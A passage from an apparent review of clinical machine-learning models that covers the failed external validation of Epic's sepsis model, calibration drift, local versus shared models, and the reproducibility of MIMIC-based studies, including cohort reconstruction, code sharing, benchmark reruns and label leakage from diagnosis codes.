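The best-known failure outside a benchmark is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Epic had trained it on data from three health systems and sold it to hundreds of hospitals without publishing how it worked. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

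The test of Epic's sepsis prediction model covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers. At a recommended threshold, it raised alarms in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. Just 183 of the patients with sepsis both set off an alarm and had not received timely antibiotics, so the model found few cases that doctors had overlooked.

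Part of the gap may arise because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. Adjusting the threshold locally, as is usually advised, could not have helped much, because at an AUROC of 0.63, lowering it catches more cases only by adding a great many false alarms.

The evaluation covers one hospital, and the model may have worked better at others. Michigan could check the model because it had its own records and staff able to analyse them. Many of Epic's customers had neither the time nor the staff to do this, and no shared benchmark included the model.

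### The same hospital, some years later

A model can also perform worse over time at the hospital where it was built. Nestor and colleagues' experiment with the change of record system in MIMIC-III is the clearest case within one hospital. Once experts had grouped the item codes, the logistic regression and the random forest lost little performance over the years, so the change of record system reduced those two models' performance much more than a decade of changes in patients and treatments did.

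A model's risk estimates can slowly become less accurate while its AUROC barely changes. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from records of the US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk because they had been fitted to an earlier rate of kidney injury, which had since changed. The random forest and the neural network stayed accurate for more patients than the regression models did.

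Recalibration is the natural remedy for this. A hospital that checks only the AUROC every year would never notice that it needed one.

### One model for everyone, or one for each hospital

PhysioNet's organisers design their contests to encourage models that work anywhere. The strongest argument for such models is that most hospitals can't build their own. If an outcome occurs in 2% of stays, an ICU with 1,000 stays a year sees 20 events a year. Collecting the 120 events needed for a reasonably precise test would take six years, by which time the early records would be out of date, and training would require more events still. A model trained at one hospital also learns that hospital's mistakes. If the doctors there regularly overlook sepsis in some group of patients, the records will label those patients healthy.

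Others reject the goal of one model for every setting. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* that demanding this can lead researchers to throw away models that would be useful in one place. On this view, a model may rely on its own hospital ordering lactate only for patients who worry clinicians, as long as the hospital keeps doing so and somebody keeps checking. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that a good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence that a model will work at the next, and that even local test results go out of date. The designers of MEDS similarly expect each hospital to fit its own model.

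The evidence supports the second camp on testing. Results at C, at I0004 and in Michigan differed from what the developers' own data had suggested, and leaving out a training hospital did not reliably show which model to choose, so every hospital should test on its own recent patients. Whether a hospital should retrain a model depends mainly on how many events it has. A large hospital predicting death in intensive care, with 10% mortality, has plenty. The small ICU with 20 events a year can still estimate its outcome rate, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, and use it to correct a shared model's risks. It can also adapt a model trained elsewhere, as Jagd and colleagues did.

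Benchmarks could do more to settle the argument. PhysioNet's organisers already hold each team's training program and labelled records from the hidden hospitals. They could score every entry at I0007 three times: unchanged, recalibrated on half of the patients, and retrained on the same half, each time testing on the other half. A hospital could then see what it would gain from recalibrating or retraining. The retrained scores would be unreliable if I0007 has few diagnosed patients, but a hospital thinking of training its own model would face the same shortage.

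## Does sharing data and benchmarks make results more reproducible?

Open data and shared benchmarks ought to help most with letting outsiders reproduce a published score. This is a narrower goal than making a model work at a new hospital, where it may fail even if its published score is correct. Ideally, a study would randomly assign research groups to shared or private data and then have outsiders rerun everyone's work, but the available evidence is weaker.

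| Evidence | What it tests | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding cohorts from published descriptions | Open data without shared code | A study of 28 papers |
| Rerunning code and comparing the numbers | Open data with shared code | Scattered reruns, some by a benchmark's own developers |
| Repeating the work with new seeds or splits | Whether the ranking of methods holds | Results from some benchmarks |
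| Comparing fields, periods or platforms | Whether sharing and reproducibility go together | Several audits, which mostly count shared data and code, not successful reruns |

### Rebuilding 28 studies from their descriptions

Everyone who uses the same version of MIMIC has the same records, so two groups that follow the same written rules should end up with the same patients. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested this on studies that predicted death. They found 328 studies that used MIMIC, of which 27 reported a mortality model, and added nine from reference lists. They dropped six that used waveforms or gave no AUROC, and two whose exclusion rules were too complex to follow.

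The remaining 28 studies contained 38 experiments, which differed in their patients, time windows or outcomes. Johnson and colleagues applied each paper's rules to MIMIC-III. They also removed records they thought every study would exclude, such as organ donors and stays under four hours. They didn't contact the original researchers, because they wanted to know how far a reader could get with the paper alone.

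In about half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap, 11,767 patients, is in the first row below.

| What the experiment predicted | Patients, published | Patients, rebuilt | Died, published | Died, rebuilt | AUROC, published | AUROC, simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, patients with enough clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% | 0.812 | 0.878 |
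| Death in hospital, acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Death within 30 days of leaving the ICU | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| Death within 30 days of leaving hospital | 31,244 | 29,572 | 3.7% | 16.4% | 0.858 | 0.959 |
| Death in hospital, PhysioNet's 2012 contest patients | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13.85% | 14.35% | 0.842 | 0.846 |

Johnson and colleagues call the cohort in the third row one of their most faithful reconstructions, and credit a PhD thesis that described the original cohort in full. The rebuilt cohort's patient count differs from the published one by only 6%. But 17.0% of the published cohort died, compared with 6.4% of the rebuilt one, so the patients or the labels may differ even when the counts are similar.

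A likely explanation for the fourth row is that the study left out patients who died in hospital. Johnson and colleagues suspected that some studies had done this without saying so, perhaps because the exclusion seemed obvious. Their figures support this. In the rebuilt cohort, 12.5% of patients died in hospital, and subtracting them from the 16.4% leaves 3.9%, close to the published 3.7%. The same study also predicted death within a year, and for that outcome, subtracting 12.5% from 24.6% gives the published 12.1%.

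Seven of the 38 experiments matched the published number of patients exactly, and in all seven that number was fixed in advance. Four used the 4,000 patients from PhysioNet's 2012 contest, and three drew a random sample of a stated size. This supports using fixed benchmark cohorts, although a fixed list of patients guarantees a matching count.

Even people who know MIMIC well can misread a benchmark's description. Johnson and colleagues, who help run the database, compared the 45,493 stays in their reconstruction with the 42,276 in Harutyunyan's benchmark. They seem to have used the wrong total, since the benchmark's task of predicting death in hospital uses only the 21,139 stays that lasted at least 48 hours.

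Johnson and colleagues also tested two standard methods on every rebuilt cohort, using simple summaries such as the lowest and highest heart rate. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did at least as well as the published model in 82% of cases, and logistic regression did so in 64%. They did not tune either method, and they took the results as a sign that careful data preparation matters more than researchers tend to assume.

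That may be true, but the comparison favors the baselines. In the fourth row, most of the patients counted as dying after leaving hospital in the rebuilt cohort had actually died in hospital, and the model could use data from the whole stay, which makes an AUROC of 0.959 less impressive. The comparison on the contest patients is fairer. In that comparison, gradient boosting matched or beat three of the four published models, while logistic regression beat only one. Many of the 28 studies also used mortality prediction only as a quick check on a method designed for something else.

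The AUROC of gradient boosting for predicting death in hospital ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across the experiments, although all the data came from the same hospital and only the patients and the time window changed. A published AUROC from MIMIC therefore means little without the code that selected the patients, and only 3 of the 28 papers had open code.

### Shared code as a remedy

Two of the three researchers also helped build a public collection of code for MIMIC, which Johnson, Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *The MIMIC Code Repository*. Its scripts turn the raw tables into variables that many studies need, such as severity scores, the start and end of mechanical ventilation, and sepsis under several definitions. Each version of a script has its own identifier, so if a paper cites it, readers can download that exact version even after someone has revised the script. Users can report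 problems publicly, and those who respond include people who work on the database.

One script in the repository corrects how sedated patients are scored on SOFA, a measure of organ failure. Part of SOFA comes from a coma scale that runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). The designers of SOFA told doctors to enter 15 for patients they could not assess because of sedation, but staff at the Boston hospital usually recorded 3. A program that uses the recorded 3 adds four points to the SOFA score of a patient whose brain may be fine. Many sepsis labels depend on a rise of two points, so putting a patient on a ventilator could look like the onset of sepsis. The script detects these cases and changes the 3 to 15.

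Johnson, Stone and colleagues compared this version of SOFA with one from an earlier research group, and the two differed markedly in how well they predicted death in the same patients. They also rebuilt a published study of arterial catheters as a document that anyone with access to MIMIC can run from start to finish, which shows that researchers can share a complete study. They did not measure whether the repository made later papers agree with each other more often.

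The repository also depends on researchers contributing their code. PhysioNet's *MIMIC derived data code repository* says that MIMIC's users have agreed to do so whenever they publish results. The 3 papers out of 28 suggest that many did not follow this agreement.

Building code sharing into the software seems to work much better. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing health records, sharing code is a standard part of the process. *OpenSAFELY* reports that all 59 papers completed on the platform by January 2024, from 11 organisations, had shared their code. In medical research as a whole, the rate of code sharing has been below 0.5% since 2016.

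Sharing code does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results, and the best evidence on how much it helps comes from outside clinical prediction. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review, describes an attempt by Hardwicke and colleagues to reproduce 35 articles with usable data from a journal that had introduced a data-sharing policy. They reproduced 11 without help and 11 more with help from the original researchers. In each of the other 13, there was at least one number they could not reproduce. A second team found that data-sharing policies improved reproducibility only slightly, but that it was much higher when researchers also shared their code. The MIMIC mortality studies fit this pattern, since all 28 used open data but almost none came with code.

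### What the audits count

*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews 511 papers from machine-learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019 and compares health with other fields.

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 55% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Released their code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
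| Reported how much their results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| Used more than one data set | 23% | 80% | 58% |

Computer vision and language processing have relied on shared benchmarks for longer, so the table suggests that benchmarks and openness go together, but it is weak evidence that one causes the other. Photographs of cats and dogs raise few privacy problems, which makes it easier both to build benchmarks and to share data. McDermott and colleagues also counted what researchers had released but did not run the code, and they warn that it may crash or give different results.

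Health papers did better than those in both other fields at reporting how much scores varied, for example between random splits of the data. Readers need this figure to judge whether a rerun agrees with the original, even when the benchmark is large. McDermott and colleagues cite a study in which published models consistently scored lower on other splits of ImageNet, a large image benchmark.

Newer audits show some progress, mostly at specialist conferences. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) used a program to search 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning for health and 2,082 papers from the medical database PubMed, all from 2018 to 2024, and concluded that 74% used private data or did not share code. About 60–70% of the conference papers mentioned a public data set, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Code sharing increased at the conferences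 but stayed below 20% in PubMed. Papers on biological signals mentioned public data most often, and papers on electronic health records shared code least often.

The program searched for the names of well-known data sets and for links to sites such as GitHub, so it could miss less famous data. When Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, they found that half used public data, but the program had found it in only a third. The program's figure for code, 23%, was right. The undercount of public data probably has little effect on the 74%, because a paper had to both use public data and share code to avoid being counted, and fewer papers shared code.

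Intensive-care researchers may be sharing code somewhat more often. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, a 2026 review, found public code for 34 (40%) of 86 studies that combined several kinds of ICU data, compared with 11% of the mortality studies in 2017. The reviews covered different kinds of study, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is progress.

### Rerunning a benchmark

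Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of their own benchmark, *SLICES*, and reported how closely the new scores matched the old ones. SLICES compares methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabeled records and then uses what it has learned to predict an outcome. The benchmark uses 74,829 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and 132,686 from eICU, separately and combined.

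The benchmark covers three ways of doing the unlabelled step:

- Masked autoencoding hides some hours of a stay and trains the network to fill in the missing measurements.
- Joint-embedding prediction trains the network to predict an internal summary of the hidden hours instead of the measurements themselves.
- Contrastive learning gives the network two partial views of each stay and trains it to match the views that belong together.

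All three versions use the same patients, 84 input variables, main network and four prediction tasks. Ill and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds. The seed determines both which patients are in the test set and the randomness in training.

They later reran some of the MIMIC-IV work with a newer version of their code, on a laptop instead of the original graphics processor.

| What they reran | Runs | Agreement with the original scores |
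|---|---|---|
| Only the last step, a simple model fitted to the stored network's output | 12 | Identical to within 0.00001 |
| Further training of the stored network on each task | 12 | All within one standard deviation |
| Everything from the unlabelled step on, with two of the original seeds | 48 | 42 within one standard deviation, all 48 within two |

The standard deviation here is the spread between the original five seeds. A limit of two standard deviations allowed one AUPRC to change by 0.048, but two independent runs would often exceed that limit. If each run's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Assuming a normal distribution, only about 40 of 48 such differences would be smaller than $2\sigma$, and 25 would be smaller than $\sigma$. The rerun's scores were clearly closer to the originals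 than that, partly because the same seed puts the same patients in the test set.

When Ill and colleagues trained the network further to predict length of stay, its error was higher than in the original runs in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.04 days on average. A difference of about an hour would not matter on a ward, but its cause is unknown. It could be chance, the change of computer, or interruptions in some of the original runs.

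Ill and colleagues also did the rerun themselves, starting from data they had already processed. The rerun therefore did not test the hardest part, which is whether someone else could select the same patients from MIMIC-IV. The 2017 reconstructions went wrong at that step.

The rankings were less stable than the scores. Ill and colleagues used each network in two ways. They froze it and fitted a simple model to its output, and they separately fine-tuned it, which means training the whole network further on the task.

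| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Frozen network, three yes-or-no tasks | Masked autoencoding has the best average AUPRC in all nine combinations of task and data |
| Fine-tuned network, same tasks | It leads in seven of the nine, often by very little |
| All four tasks, with ordinary models trained from scratch included | The ordinary models lead in six of twelve combinations |
| Frozen network, length of stay | Contrastive learning leads in all three data sets, but in only one after a change in how the simple model was trained |

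The last change was to how the simple model was trained. The first version trained it to reduce squared errors but scored it on absolute errors. When Ill and colleagues trained it on something close to absolute error, masked autoencoding had the lowest error on eICU and on the combined data. A paper that used only the first version could have reported a different method as best, even if anyone could reproduce its scores.

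### Reruns without the original code

Reruns that start from a paper's description do worse. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease* describes attempts to reproduce five published results, three of which failed. One program reportedly recognised the disease from EEG recordings with 98% accuracy, but the rebuilt version reached 62%. The original researchers had not released their code, so the rebuilt version may lack some undocumented step, such as starting from a pretrained network, and outsiders cannot tell whether the 98% was right. Five papers are too few to estimate a failure rate.

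Organisers who hold the code and fresh data can test whether a result holds up on new recordings. The best algorithm in the Melbourne seizure contest lost only 6.7% of its AUROC on held-out recordings. Shared software can also help researchers replicate a disappointing result. Jagd and colleagues used YAIB's code and found, as earlier groups had, that a model trained on one ICU database does not transfer well to another.

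A method with good published evidence can also fail on a new task. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. They used MIMIC-IV, with three prediction tasks and three types of network. To check an explanation, they removed the inputs rated important and measured how much the prediction changed, then did the same with the inputs rated unimportant. They compared each method with a control that picked inputs at random.

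| Method | Comparisons lost to random choice |
|---|---|
| LIME | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 of 9 |
| GIM | 2 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0 of 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 of 9 |
| Chefer's method (only for networks with attention) | 0 of 6 |

Fan and colleagues call this a reproducibility study, but they ran a new comparison instead of repeating the original experiments. GIM, for example, was designed for large language models, so its failure on small clinical networks doesn't contradict its earlier results. The study is better evidence that a good result on one task may not carry over to another, even when everyone has the code.

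AI agents could make all of these checks much less work for people, since much of that work is installing old software and deciding what a vague sentence meant. SLICES includes a very small trial in which a software agent followed the released instructions on a fresh system, using 80 artificial patients and short training runs. Ill and colleagues point out that this did not test the selection of real patients, the construction of labels or any published score. An agent that tested these would need permission to read the records, and PhysioNet's rules on sending credentialed data to outside companies limit which models could be used.

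### Is sharing the cause?

Even if results on open benchmarks are easier to reproduce, the benchmarks may not be the reason. A careful group is probably more likely to choose open data, publish its code and get the right answer. Wu and colleagues found that papers with public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither, but the cause is similarly unclear. Openness may attract readers, but well-known groups may also share more.

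The more convincing comparisons keep some of these things fixed. In the 2017 study, one team rebuilt cohorts from one hospital's data, and it could be sure of having the right patients only in the four experiments that used a ready-made contest cohort. At the journal Hardwicke studied, the policy applied to everyone who published there, careful or not, and reproducing the results still often took help. OpenSAFELY requires researchers to share their code, although they still choose whether to use the platform. On this evidence, fixing the cohort and releasing the code improves reproducibility more than opening the data alone, which has a fairly small effect.

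Part of that larger effect is automatic, because rerunning the same program on the same file with the same seed should give the same number even if the analysis is flawed.

### The same mistake many times over

Many studies that use MIMIC predict events during an admission from diagnosis codes that coders finalise only after the patient has left. This is the kind of leak that Yang and colleagues produced by misdating diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this.

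Ramadan and colleagues trained models on diagnosis codes alone to show how much the codes can reveal. Using data from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, better than published models that also had the rest of the record. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors. Another model used the code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such a minor injury mainly when the patient is stable.

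Some of the 37 results may still be valid. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors already know about when the patient arrives, and Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the models without the codes. But if several groups made the same mistake, their results would seem to confirm each other.

Sharing can spread such errors. Wu and colleagues point out that many studies reuse earlier groups' data-preparation code, which may never have been checked. Some public data sets also contain the problem themselves. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit, describes two autism-screening data sets in which a rule computes the label from questionnaire answers that models also receive as inputs. A model can get a near-perfect score by learning that rule.

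Fan and colleagues' interpretation study may have a related weakness. Its networks predict death from diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96. The paper leaves the details of data preparation to the code. If the inputs include codes from the patient's final admission, those codes may leak the outcome, and the best interpretation methods may be accurately showing how the networks use them.

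Defenders of open data can reply that anyone can check this, because the code and the rules for getting the data are public. Ramadan and colleagues could count the 37 studies only because outsiders can find out what MIMIC's codes mean and when coders assign them. They suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private records, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

A benchmark can also make an error easier to notice. In an early version of SLICES, every method predicted kidney injury with an AUROC above 0.97. Such high scores were implausible for every method, though a single method with that score might have looked like a breakthrough. Ill and colleagues found that the label and input periods overlapped, and they corrected the error before publication. They saw test scores before settling the final design, though mostly for versions with different labels or inputs.

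The reply is more convincing about finding errors than about correcting them. The 37 studies used diagnosis codes even though MIMIC's warnings about them were available. Correcting a database or script also doesn't change the papers already published using the old version. For any of the 37 that shared working code, someone could now remove the diagnosis codes, rerun the program and publish the new score next to the old one. Only the hospital's own researchers could do that for a study on private records.
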